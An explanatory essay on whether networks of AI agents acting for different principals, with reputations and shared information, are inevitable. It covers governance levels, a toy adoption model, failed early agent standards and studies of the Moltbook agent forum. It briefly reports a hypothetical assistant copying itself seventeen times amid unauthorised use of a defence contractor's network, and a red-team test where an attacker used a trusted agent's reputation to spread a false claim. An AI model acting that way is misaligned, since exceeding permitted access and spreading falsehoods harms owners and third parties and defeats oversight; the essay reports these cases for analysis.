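# Are large networks of AI agents with reputations and shared information inevitable, and what would follow?

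## What a network of AI agents is

A network of AI agents is a group of AI programs that act for different people or organisations and can affect one another by exchanging messages, using the same records or trading. A shopper's program and a shop's program arguing over a refund already form a small network. Much larger ones may follow. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raises the possibility that dealings between agents will outnumber dealings that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well. Whether such networks are inevitable is a separate question from whether they would have the reputations and shared information that human markets rely on.

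### Agents, principals and links

A large language model on its own produces text in reply to text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in software that runs a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, and the software carries out that step with a tool such as a web browser or payment service, then returns the result to the model, which plans the next step. If someone asks for a hotel near a conference, an ordinary chatbot gives advice, whereas an agent can look up the venue, find that the nearest hotel is full, try the next one and book it.

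In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the loop to decide what counts as an agent. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for Australia's industry department. They split the software around the model into two parts. The harness runs the loop, translates the model's text into actions, and may pause for a person's approval. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to services. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, for example if one has a company credit card and the other has a search engine. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output looks like what people would call planning in a person, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

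Many copies of one design can also run at once. Each copy has its own context, meaning the text and history available to the model, and behaves as a separate agent.

The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and to whom its actions trace back, such as a traveller or a supermarket. The company that trained the model is usually not the principal. For example, a shop and its customer may both use agents that run on the same company's model, even though the shop wants a higher price and the customer wants a lower one.

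A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Agents can be linked by messages, but also without ever addressing each other. Two colleagues' scheduling agents are linked if they write to the same calendar, since each has to work around the other's entries. Two sellers' agents on a marketplace are linked if one reads the other's listing and undercuts the price. Once agents are linked, the behaviour of the network no longer follows from the design of any single agent.

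Many groups of linked agents are only teams. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, with a shared forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. Those agents all had the same operator and the same goal. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) instead describes an internal test platform with more than 100 agents, each of which acted for a particular human. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, exchanged currency and traded goods. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

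"Agent network" here means a network whose agents act for different principals. The principals' interests can diverge, so an agent may do better for its own principal by bargaining hard or withholding information. No principal can rewrite the instructions of everyone else's agents.

### Three levels of governance

Who sets the rules is a separate question from how many principals there are. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance shared by any two agents that interact.

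Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In a company's IT help desk, for example, one agent might sort an employee's password request and another might reset the password. Trust is easy to establish because the organisation knows where each agent came from. Microsoft's platform probably belongs at this level too, even if it has many principals, because one company could switch it off. The boundary is unclear, though, because Reid and colleagues allow "organisation" to mean a division or even a team. By that definition, a large firm whose departments run their own agents is no longer under singular governance.

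In federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have all accepted. One example is an online marketplace where sellers' pricing agents compete under the operator's terms. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because a shared international framework covers both ends. Such a framework has an agreement layer, which settles obligations, liability and disputes, and a layer of shared infrastructure, such as message formats and identity systems. The members may write the rules together, or a single mediator may set them. Members' interests may coincide, as when banks pool signs of fraud, or conflict, as when sellers compete.

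An open environment has no central authority, and agents deal with counterparties they have no information about. A personal assistant that runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, can check its owner in to a flight or use a customer-service system on the open web without a list of approved counterparties. Neither side can be sure whom the other represents, or even whether the other is a machine, so distrust is the sensible default. Participants can reduce it by voluntarily adopting common standards and ways to verify one another, but nobody can make the rest join. With each step toward an open environment, the means of control move further from the individual company.

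Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a level by choosing to operate there, but their own warning about customer-facing systems suggests that it may also enter one without choosing to. For example, a shop might build a service agent for human customers, and one customer might have an AI browser handle their complaint. The shop's agent would then be dealing with an agent the shop does not govern.

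### What reputation does for people, and why agents are different

Reputation is a large part of why people can buy from strangers. Buyers can learn how a seller treated earlier customers, and the seller has something to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on the economics of reputation in agent markets, explains that if future customers look at past conduct before they choose, a good record brings a seller more demand, larger transactions and higher revenue later. This deters cheating only if the future income is worth more than the immediate gain from cheating, and only if customers can recognize a seller who has cheated before.

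Shared information saves each person from having to learn everything alone. People ask neighbours, read reviews and look at prices to learn from others' experiences, so they don't have to try every restaurant or used-car dealer in town.

Anthropic groups both with devices such as courts and peer review, and argues that they all change the reward for lying or for believing too easily, without making people better judges of the truth. It says that agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose". That is slightly overstated, given the votes and scores on Microsoft's platform. But a score on one company's test platform falls far short of a reputation that follows a trader for decades, and some properties of agents make that kind of reputation hard to build.

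Anyone with the right access can copy an agent. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that human institutions developed around people who learn skills slowly and remain one person, whereas a copy of an agent can have the original's skill without its account or contract history. In their simulation, sixteen provider agents and sixteen exact copies planned routes for eight customers. Under one set of rules, each copy entered the market as a new supplier. Under another, it was extra capacity that the original's owner licensed out. Under a third, it was a successor that took over the original's standing commitment but not its money. The technical work was identical in all the runs, but the market had 40 participants when copies counted as suppliers or successors and 24 when they were licensed.

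People have to make a rule about whether a copy of a well-regarded agent deserves the original's reputation, because the software does not settle it. The simulation contained no failed tasks and did not test incentives, so it provides no evidence about which rule would work best.

Replacing an agent is also easy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household in 2030 whose assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI is investigating unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one actor or eighteen. The paper argues that the law must at least be able to tie every action to a human principal. Dismissal and liability do little to deter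 an agent whose identity lasts only an afternoon, but they can still deter its principal if someone can find them.

Such a network is attractive because information spreads through it quickly, but that speed also creates much of the danger. On Microsoft's platform, a timer activated every agent every few minutes, and according to Microsoft Research, information that one agent receives can cross a network of always-on agents in minutes. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through linked agents faster than a person can intervene, and that review procedures designed for human pace become backlogged.

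Economics applies to AI agents, at least in part. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that language models can behave like textbook economic actors in matters of choice, risk and time, but caution that the way developers build AI systems can make their behaviour depart from theory. Much of ordinary management also applies to agents. Firms already give each employee only the access the job needs, and they don't let the person who requests a payment approve it. Reid and colleagues see no reason to reinvent these practices for agents.

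### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call agent networks inevitable can mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one meaning easily passes for evidence for another.

People who call these networks inevitable may mean that they will arise whatever anyone does. Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, has defended a similar claim about AI in general. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, published a rebuttal that lists the company's theses, including that full automation is inevitable and that people do not control their technological trajectory. The institute accepts that some inventions have to precede others, since nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution, but argues that people still choose what to prioritise at any given stage. The claim would be hard to defend for agent networks, because it requires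 showing that even a joint decision by governments and companies to hold them back would fail.

A weaker claim is that the networks are bound to happen unless many parties act together. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the mechanism in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A new technology at first only gives groups an option, which many can ignore. But once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. For example, Japan had limited its own technological development for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years it was rushing to catch up.

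If agent networks work like that, one firm's refusal changes very little, but a broad agreement might change a lot. Anthropic calls the trajectory "hard to slow", which fits this weaker claim better than the strong one.

Or they may mean that it is already happening. Microsoft Research wrote in April 2026 that agents of different users and organisations were beginning to interact, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is one place where they do. Counting such networks can settle this claim but not the other two, because a network that exists can stay small or die out. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and start-ups. They describe the patterns they found as the shape of an early market and "not a forecast of its destination".

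Whether these networks are inevitable may well depend on the level of governance. A company that runs every agent on its help desk can stop at any time, so such teams will spread only if many firms separately find them worth the money. A federated network needs several organisations to accept common rules, and a few refusals can keep one from forming. However, a seller may feel pressure to join once its rivals and customers have.

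In open environments, agents can become linked without anyone's approval. The technical barrier to deploying an agent is low, and consumers, unlike employees, don't have to consult a risk department. One person who sends an agent onto the web creates links, and preventing all such links would require a great many parties to act at once. However, someone has to build and maintain the directories, identity checks and reputation records, which Reid and colleagues found largely immature in open environments.

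## The argument that agent networks will spread

Most people who expect agent networks to spread hold the conditional view that they will spread unless many parties act together, although their wording is sometimes stronger. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) says that the growth of agents and of common standards for them signals the "inevitable emergence of a new economic layer". Shortly afterwards, it assumes that a vast agent economy will emerge by accident "unless a change is made". If a change could prevent this economy, it isn't inevitable, so the paper's reasoning supports only the conditional view.

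Marro and Torr (2025) are similarly inconsistent in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. They write that agents make interoperability, the ability of different companies' services to exchange data, "effectively unavoidable", but in their formal statement of position they claim only that agents have the potential to make it inevitable.

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in order, but it can be pieced together from what they and others have written:

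1. Agents become cheap to build and run, so there will be a great many of them.
2. Agents meet by default, because they use the same email, code repositories and shared documents as everyone else.
3. Agents that use other agents' knowledge and services outperform agents that work alone, so people who keep theirs disconnected fall behind.
4. Agents that deal with strangers need a way to tell whom to trust, and this demand gives rise to reputation systems.
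5. No single person, company or government can stop the process.

The conclusion is that large networks of agents, with reputations and shared information, will form unless many parties coordinate to prevent them.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about cost is probably true. Microsoft Research says agent networks are emerging partly because better language models and chips make agents easier to build. In *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, Chopra, a doctoral student at MIT, writes that a person can maintain about 150 meaningful relationships, whereas an agent could coordinate with thousands of others at once. He expects millions of agents to deal with one another directly "soon".

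A million agents that each search the web for their owner do not make a network. A cheap agent can also be expensive to connect, since its owner has to secure it, check what it agrees to and pay for its mistakes. And agents are still weak at the interaction a network requires. According to Anthropic, they work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result. They struggle when the other agent is more like a long-lived peer with its own goals, as another company's agent would be.

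Microsoft Research also supplies the premise that agents will meet by default, saying that assistants such as Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT, and existing platforms such as email and GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code), bring agents into "constant contact". This seems right, but such contact is limited. If a supplier's agent emails an invoice to a customer's agent, the invoice doesn't show how the supplier has treated anyone else, and the customer can stop its agent from reading outside mail.

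The argument depends most on the claim that connected agents outperform isolated ones, but the evidence often offered for it compares agents with people, or strong agents with weak ones. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only because agents outcompete people on speed or cost. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Anthropic's test of 45 coordinating agents is more directly relevant, but its results were mixed and all the agents worked for one operator.

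Tomašev and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how connecting agents could benefit their users. Two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One person cares less about the booking, so their assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something that person wants more. An assistant that couldn't deal with the other one would be unable to make this trade, however capable it was.

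The demand for reputation is plausible, but whether anyone will meet it is a separate question. The last part of this section returns to that question.

Anthropic gives little argument for calling the trajectory "hard to slow", but Tomašev and colleagues give more. They discuss permeability, which is how far events in an agent economy can affect the human economy and the reverse. Permeability results from human choices, but no single actor controls it. Changing it would require solving a collective action problem, in which many people might prefer a different outcome but none can bring it about alone.

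This argument is convincing if thousands of firms make the decisions separately, but less so if most agents reach their customers through a handful of marketplaces or run on a few companies' models, because then one company's decision could matter a great deal. Even an actor that can't stop the spread of agent networks may be able to slow or redirect it.

### When joining pays

A small model shows how much these premises can support. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Suppose a firm has to decide whether to let its agents deal with other firms' agents. Joining pays

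s + b·x − c

where s is the benefit of joining even if nobody else does, x is the share of other firms that have joined (from 0 to 1), b is the extra benefit when all of them have joined, and c is the cost. Staying out pays nothing. Joining is therefore worthwhile once x exceeds (c − s)/b.

Let s = 1, b = 10 and c = 4. The first firm to join would get 1 − 4 = −3. Every firm faces the same calculation, so the network may never start, even though each firm would gain 1 + 10 − 4 = 7 if they all joined. A newcomer still loses 1 when a fifth of the others have joined, but gains 2 when half have. The tipping point is 0.3, above which each new member makes joining more attractive for the rest and below which members have a reason to leave.

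Now let s = 5. The first firm gains 5 − 4 = 1 even if no other firm joins, so joining is worthwhile from the start.

| Situation | s | b | c | Joining pays once x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little use alone | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Useful alone | 5 | 10 | 4 | no minimum: it pays at once |
| Little use alone, low cost | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Little use alone, higher liability | 1 | 10 | 7 | 0.6 |
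| Useful alone, higher liability | 5 | 10 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Little use alone, prohibitive cost | 1 | 10 | 12 | never |

Cheaper agents lower c, and they also raise s if they can do useful work without other agents. Contact through email lowers c too, since the firm doesn't have to set up a new channel. The knowledge and services of other agents count toward b. A good reputation system would raise b by helping firms find better partners, and lower c by preventing some losses to cheats.

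A large b cannot start a network by itself, although people who argue that networks are inevitable tend to emphasize it. In the first row of the table, raising b from 10 to 100 lowers the tipping point from 0.3 to 0.03, but the first firm to join still loses 3. Whether any firm will join first depends on s and c.

The premise that no single actor can stop the process depends on how much one actor can lower x. With a thousand firms of equal importance, one refusal lowers x by 0.001 and costs each of the others 0.01, which they would hardly notice. But if one marketplace accounts for 40 per cent of the firms' possible dealings and shuts agents out, x could fall from 0.6 to 0.2, which is below the tipping point in the first row.

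Law affects the spread of agent networks mainly by changing c. If courts hold a firm responsible for every bad bargain its agent strikes, c might rise from 4 to 7. A network that would have started unaided (s = 5) would then need a fifth of the other firms to join first. Legal clarity can lower c, because a firm that doesn't know who will pay for a mistake has to allow for the worst case. Marro and Torr describe some of what agents do on other companies' websites as a legal grey area, since terms of service routinely prohibit automated access.

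Rules about access also affect b. If half of the useful services block agents, b might drop from 10 to 5, which raises the tipping point in the first row from 0.3 to 0.6. People can also lower costs deliberately. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives the example of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which small sites struggled to adopt until the organisation Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates widely available.

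Real firms differ, which can make it easier for a network to start. Suppose 35 per cent of firms have s = 5 and the rest have s = 1. The first group joins at once, which brings x to 0.35, and the others then find it worthwhile to follow. If only 20 per cent have s = 5, the network stops growing at a fifth of the firms. McKean, Shorter and colleagues (2007), in *Technology Diffusion*, studied why an earlier generation of agents had not spread. They note that early adopters are usually those with the most pressing needs, and that a powerful customer can force adoption. General Electric, for example, insisted that most of its suppliers, even law firms, bid for its business in online auctions.

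The model also assumes that a firm loses nothing by staying out. That is wrong if its rivals gain at its expense, as in Allan Dafoe's argument. Suppose that only 2 of the 10 units in b are a real gain, and the other 8 are losses that a firm avoids by joining. Once everyone has joined, each firm gets 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, whereas each would get 0 if there were no network. But a firm that left on its own would get −8, so it stays.

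So a network can spread and last while making every member worse off. Bargaining between assistants might turn out this way. Tomašev and colleagues think it plausible that users will want their assistants to negotiate ever more frequently to get the best deals. At least part of one user's gain in such a contest is another user's loss.

### The forecasts of twenty years ago

People have predicted open networks of agents before, in some detail. In 1996, researchers and companies founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) to write common standards for agents. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a history of the field, explains that FIPA's message language was very formal. Each message came with the conditions under which an agent could send it and its intended effect.

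A more famous vision appeared in *Scientific American* as *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001). It describes a woman called Lucy whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy instructs her agent through a handheld browser, and the agent looks up the prescribed treatment so that it can arrange the appointments. For this to work, websites would have to label their content in a form that machines could interpret. According to the subtitle, such content would "unleash a revolution of new possibilities".

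In October of that year, the Agentcities project launched agent platforms in 14 cities worldwide. Within six months there were 41 platforms in 21 countries, linked by FIPA standards and central directories of agents and services. In *The Agentcities Network Architecture*, Willmott, Dale and colleagues called the network the largest agent environment ever deployed. They also admitted that nobody had seriously tested it with substantial applications, and listed identity, reputation and trust among the unsolved problems.

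Around 2003, AgentLink, a European project to promote agent technology, published a forecast called *Agent Technology*. *Agent Technology* predicted that by about 2006 to 2008 any agent that met published standards would be able to take part in systems for particular fields, such as trade between businesses. "Truly open and fully-scalable" systems would follow from about 2009. The forecast described its predictions as bold and said that the dates marked the beginning of development, not full take-up. It also left aside how anyone would make money from agents, which in hindsight was a large omission.

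The open networks did not arrive. Petrova and colleagues quote Berners-Lee and his co-authors conceding in 2006 that the idea of the Semantic Web "remains largely unrealised". A year later, McKean and colleagues knew of only a small number of commercial agent systems. Researchers' enthusiasm was a poor guide to whether the networks would arrive, since work on semantic web services peaked as a share of computer science publications in 2008, two years after that concession. In the first five months of 2026, the share for "agentic AI" was more than five times that peak.

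McKean and colleagues' explanation of the failure fits the model well. They describe agent technologies as network goods, like the fax machine, which is of little use to a company until its business partners have one. Most applications required several organisations to take part and had little value unless most of them did, so s was close to zero. Meanwhile, c was high. Telecommunications companies paid for research on agents but rarely let them onto their main networks because of the risk. Rival standards gave everyone else a reason to wait. Petrova and colleagues report that even agents in Agentcities, which followed the same standard, needed additional agreements before they could work together.

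Defenders of today's forecasts can answer that the agents have changed. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was "not the network, but the nodes", meaning individual agents could not reason well enough to be worth connecting. Lucy's agent would have needed the clinic to label its data, but an agent built on a language model can read the clinic's ordinary booking page. Marro and Torr report that the best success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks that agents carry out on websites, rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, against 78.24 per cent for people. So s no longer depends on anyone else's preparations, which is a good reason to think the old failure won't simply repeat.

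But Petrova and colleagues give a second explanation that fits poorly with the first. They say the main obstacle to the Semantic Web was a lack of incentives, because labelling data was expensive and no business model covered the cost. Language models remove much of that cost, but they do not give a shop a reason to admit an agent that will compare its prices with a rival's, or a company a reason to share what it has learned about its suppliers.

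The record is therefore weak evidence against the forecast that agents will meet on the existing web. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of shared directories and reputation records, which someone must pay for before they have many users.

### Firms may prefer closed networks

A company can want agents without wanting them to deal with agents from outside the company. AgentLink expected substantial demand for closed systems to continue for the foreseeable future, because open ones raise security problems. That part of its forecast has held up better than the dates it predicted. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents across companies, acknowledges that current deployments "remain platform-centric and tied to proprietary interfaces". *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes a first wave of language-model products in which each provider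 built its own separate stack.

Closed networks are also easier to start. McKean and colleagues describe three insurers, in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, that had to settle claims from car accidents abroad. Their staff exchanged information by phone, fax and email because the companies' systems were incompatible and the data confidential. A Dutch firm built agents that represented each company's data and released specified items only to agents with permission. The time needed to identify a client and claim fell from six months to two minutes.

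For an insurer, the relevant x is the share of participants among the companies it deals with on such claims. Three companies can bring that share to 1 by signing a contract, while an open network has to attract a large part of the world before the share is as high.

Marro and Torr think platforms that try to shut out other companies' agents will fail anyway. A platform can refuse to offer an interface for other companies' software, but it still has to show pages to its human customers, and an agent can use those pages. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can interact with a computer in any way a person can. If so, a company gains little by keeping its technical interfaces private.

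This reply works against only one kind of barrier. It doesn't show that platforms must tolerate the agents they detect, and Marro and Torr describe platforms that forbid automated access or lead suspected AI crawlers into mazes of nonsense pages. They also concede that lock-in may move elsewhere. A company whose agents became popular enough could bargain with every service those agents use, and smaller services might suffer.

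Closed networks are still agent networks as long as their members have different interests. The preference for them mainly counts against the prediction that everybody will share one network. In *The Agent Network*, the machine-learning researcher Mihaela van der Schaar proposes such a "single, unified network" of millions of agents belonging to individuals, companies and institutions, with layers for discovery, negotiation, task execution and governance. But she accepts that private networks may continue alongside it.

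*Towards an Agent-First Web* predicts that large companies will adopt its design early, that standards will follow, and that deployment will eventually be universal. But it also lists the need for universal adoption as an open problem, and the first firm to join would have to rely on the others following. Many networks with different rules and some traffic between them seem more likely, at least for some years. Petrova and colleagues show that parts of the Semantic Web survived in roughly this way. By 2016, more than 31 per cent of web pages carried labels from a shared vocabulary called Schema.org, but the services that used such data were specialised or centralised.

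### Can the forecast bring itself about?

A firm deciding whether to join has to guess what others will do. When s = 1, a firm that expects half of the others to join will join, and one that expects a tenth to join will stay out. If most firms share either expectation, it comes true. A confident statement that agent networks are inevitable could therefore help create them.

Some of the confident predictions come from companies with a stake in whether agent networks spread. Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find and message one another, and Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. Even when such companies predict agent networks in good faith, their predictions give other firms a reason to prepare, whether or not the argument is sound.

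Treating agent networks as inevitable can also hide the option of not building them. Tomašev and colleagues write that the challenge is "not whether to create this ecosystem, but how to architect it". Marro and Torr put their strategic question in almost the same way. Yet Tomašev and colleagues also hold that the outcome results from human choices and that coordination could change it. If so, it is still fair to ask whether to build agent networks, at least for particular kinds of network. The Cosmos Institute made a similar criticism of claims that full automation is inevitable.

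The earlier forecasts suggest that belief alone does not achieve much. AgentLink's roadmap had European public funding, and IBM, Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft were then investing in agent research, but the open systems it predicted did not appear on schedule. Shared optimism may carry firms past a tipping point once, but they will leave the network if the benefits are smaller or the costs larger than they expected.

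When s = 5, expectations don't matter, because joining is worthwhile whatever the others do. So the worry applies mostly to things that are worthless without wide participation, such as a common registry or a shared reputation record, and much less to a shopping agent that is already useful on ordinary websites.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely, because readers who take its warnings seriously may act to change what happens. Anthropic and Microsoft Research published theirs together with experiments in which networks of agents went wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues use theirs to argue for deliberately designed agent markets.

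### Links do not guarantee working reputations

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that demand for information about reputations will be met. People often want things that nobody has enough reason to provide. Reporting a bad seller honestly takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to other buyers. A business with many satisfied customers may also prefer to keep its records private, because sharing them would help its competitors.

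Agent networks can form before they have working reputation systems. Agentcities connected 41 platforms while its builders were still considering how to establish identity and trust. More recently, according to Microsoft Research, an early social network solely for agents attracted tens of thousands of them within days of its launch and quickly filled with spam and scams. Reputation systems can also mislead a network's members. On Microsoft's own test platform, which kept reputation scores, an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to spread a false claim.

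The best reply is that demand attracts companies that lose money when trust breaks down. Petrova and colleagues note that Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have all introduced protocols for payments by agents. They conclude that further progress depends less on protocol design than on the infrastructure that payment networks, regulators and standards bodies are now building. Van der Schaar's proposal also includes a mechanism for rating agents on past performance and adherence to community standards. But she presents it as something people would have to build, and her proposal is not evidence that they will.

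Users can also satisfy the demand more simply, by having their agents avoid strangers. A shopper who worries about fraud can tell an agent to buy only from a few well-known companies, or only through a marketplace that vets its sellers and refunds its customers. The agent would have little use for a reputation that follows sellers across the open web, and the marketplace would have little reason to share its records.

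## How far agent networks have spread so far

By mid-2026, companies were running many agents but had deliberately connected very few. In their consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found mostly assistants for staff and tightly limited agents for customers.

### What companies run

Inside companies, agents write code, do research for staff and arrange meetings or travel. Firms favour tasks whose results a person can review or, for code, a program can test. Office software makers have built agents into products people already use, so employees with no technical background get them by default.

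These agents interact mostly by accident, for example when two employees' agents edit the same document. Coding agents start helper agents to work on parts of a job in parallel, but all the helpers serve the same user. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a firm intentionally connect agents from several departments through an explicit protocol, though they expect this would eventually make firms more efficient.

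Firms restrict customer-facing agents much more tightly, because a bad answer can damage the firm's reputation and, in finance, may also break regulations. A typical agent extracts information from submitted documents, or answers questions from a handbook and refuses when it finds no relevant source. Several agents may handle one query, but usually the first passes the whole conversation to a specialist and stops, so only one is active at a time. This leaves little room for agents to misunderstand each other or to solve unusual problems. It isn't yet clear whether highly autonomous agents have any viable use in dealing with customers. Start-ups can take more risks, but most of those Reid and colleagues knew of were also selling tightly limited agents.

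Consumers, who don't need a risk department's approval, have been bolder than companies. They give open-ended requests to agents that run on OpenClaw or Hermes, a similar system, and some of these agents have begun using companies' customer services.

The evidence for this picture is thin. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for telling them about industry practice, and their account of the market doesn't count firms, agents or transactions. Insurers and banks are also more cautious than most businesses. The consultations are decent evidence that established firms of this kind were not building agent networks in mid-2026, but not of how common such networks were elsewhere, and the market may have changed in the several months since.

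### Moltbook

The best-documented network of agents with different owners is Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, while people are supposed to only watch. It opened on 28 January 2026 and by 2 February had, by its own count, more than 1.5 million sign-ups.

Far fewer agents were active. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected public posts and comments from the first twelve days and found 15,083 active accounts, about 1 per cent of the claimed sign-ups. Their collection missed some content and did not include accounts that never wrote anything. Even so, sign-ups were clearly a poor measure of the network's size.

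Within days, the cloud security company Wiz found that the site had exposed sensitive data from its back end. In *A Social Media Network Exclusively for AI Agents*, a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, LampLighter (2026) gives third-hand figures of 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. An access token works much like a password, so anyone who had an agent's token could probably have posted in its name. According to Price and colleagues, the flaw also implied that the site had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person ran an account.

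Some of the most famous posts on Moltbook were about "Crustafarianism", a religion with many teachings on memory and identity. An agent may have come up with such things unprompted, or its owner may have told it what to write. Price and colleagues conclude that the public record isn't enough to determine how much came from human prompting. The same problem arises on 1F916, another forum for agents. It has no accounts, and its welcome text, which Howard Rheingold (2026) shared in August, openly states that people can post there by hand.

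Moltbook also steered the agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent running on OpenClaw joins by installing a file of instructions. It then fetches a checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Regular activity therefore doesn't show that the agent or its owner had any purpose in being there.

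The number of owners is also uncertain. To register an agent, a person had to confirm it by email and with a post on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of which were linked to exactly one agent, and concluded that nobody was running a bot farm. That conclusion seems too strong, because 71 per cent of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one person can open many such accounts.

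Meta later acquired the site, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026). The site evidently stayed active for some time after its initial fame. Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected 1.3 million posts by 9 March, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. These totals are cumulative, so they don't show how many agents still take part. The number taking part each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February, then fell steadily until the March collection ended.

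### What the agents did there

Zerhoudi and colleagues asked whether Moltbook worked as a social network or only looked like one. They collected posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and compared the agents' behaviour with published figures for human sites.

They counted 1,151,825 one-way links, each meaning that one agent had responded to another. Only 18,855 pairs of agents responded to each other. Each of those pairs contains two links, so agents returned about 3.3 per cent of the links, compared with 30 to 60 per cent in many human communities. Price and colleagues had found a lower figure of about 1 per cent, but they counted only comments made directly on posts, so they missed authors' replies to commenters further down the thread.

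Comments came quickly but rarely started conversations. Half of the posts that received any comment got the first one within 55 seconds, but 91.4 per cent of post authors never commented in their own threads. In 85.6 per cent of threads, no comment received a reply. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Moltbook's interface made deep threads hard to collect, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered full threads for only 7,243 of the most-discussed posts. Almost all comments (97.3 per cent) had no upvotes.

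Most agents also stopped posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues write in their summary that 96.5 per cent had done so more than two days before the collection ended. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, which excludes one-time visitors, the figure was 92.7 per cent (49,891 of 53,809). Two days is a long silence for an agent scheduled to visit every half hour, which would have made nearly a hundred visits in that time. Some agents may still have been visiting without writing, since a new checklist introduced around 1 March roughly halved the number of posts.

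Garcia and his co-authors give a more favorable picture. They found many of the patterns seen on human forums. A few agents and posts account for most of the activity, and interest in a post fades over time much as it does among people. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of a discussion.

These results are consistent with the low reciprocity. Thousands of agents that each comment on whatever is at the top of the feed will produce a few enormous threads and many ignored ones. Their activity can therefore statistically resemble a human forum's even if no two agents ever hold a conversation or form a relationship.

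The checklist may explain much of what was missing. Zerhoudi and colleagues obtained 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared behaviour before and after each change. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect, and the checklist never included upvoting as a step. The 97.3 per cent may therefore be due more to that omission than to agents being unable to tell good comments from bad.

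Before-and-after comparisons are risky on a site that was changing this fast, though. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community on 14 February, such posts there fell by 83 per cent, but other posting fell too, and the share of posts about cryptocurrency went down only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Later that month, the site introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before their posts became public, and at the same time loosened its rules on following other agents. The share of posts flagged as spam then rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent, and it's hard to say which change was responsible.

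### Why studies disagree about karma

Moltbook gives each agent a karma score, which is supposed to rise as other agents vote for what it writes. Karma is the closest thing the site has to a reputation, and researchers have reached very different conclusions about it.

Ting and colleagues call karma a robust indicator of trust between agents, because agents with more karma also had more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues call it a data structure that filters nothing. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, compared karma with the quality of what agents wrote by having a language model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters.

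The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Karma compared with | r | Sample | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.43 | Authors of 3,050 posts | Ting and colleagues |
| Followers | 0.001 | 40-day collection, over 120,000 agents | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Posts and comments written | 0.05 | 40-day collection, over 120,000 agents | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
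| Judged quality of comments | 0.02 | 5,000 most active commenters | Chard and colleagues |

The studies disagree partly because they compare karma with different things. Popularity, hard work and good judgement don't necessarily go together, whether on a forum for agents or on one for people.

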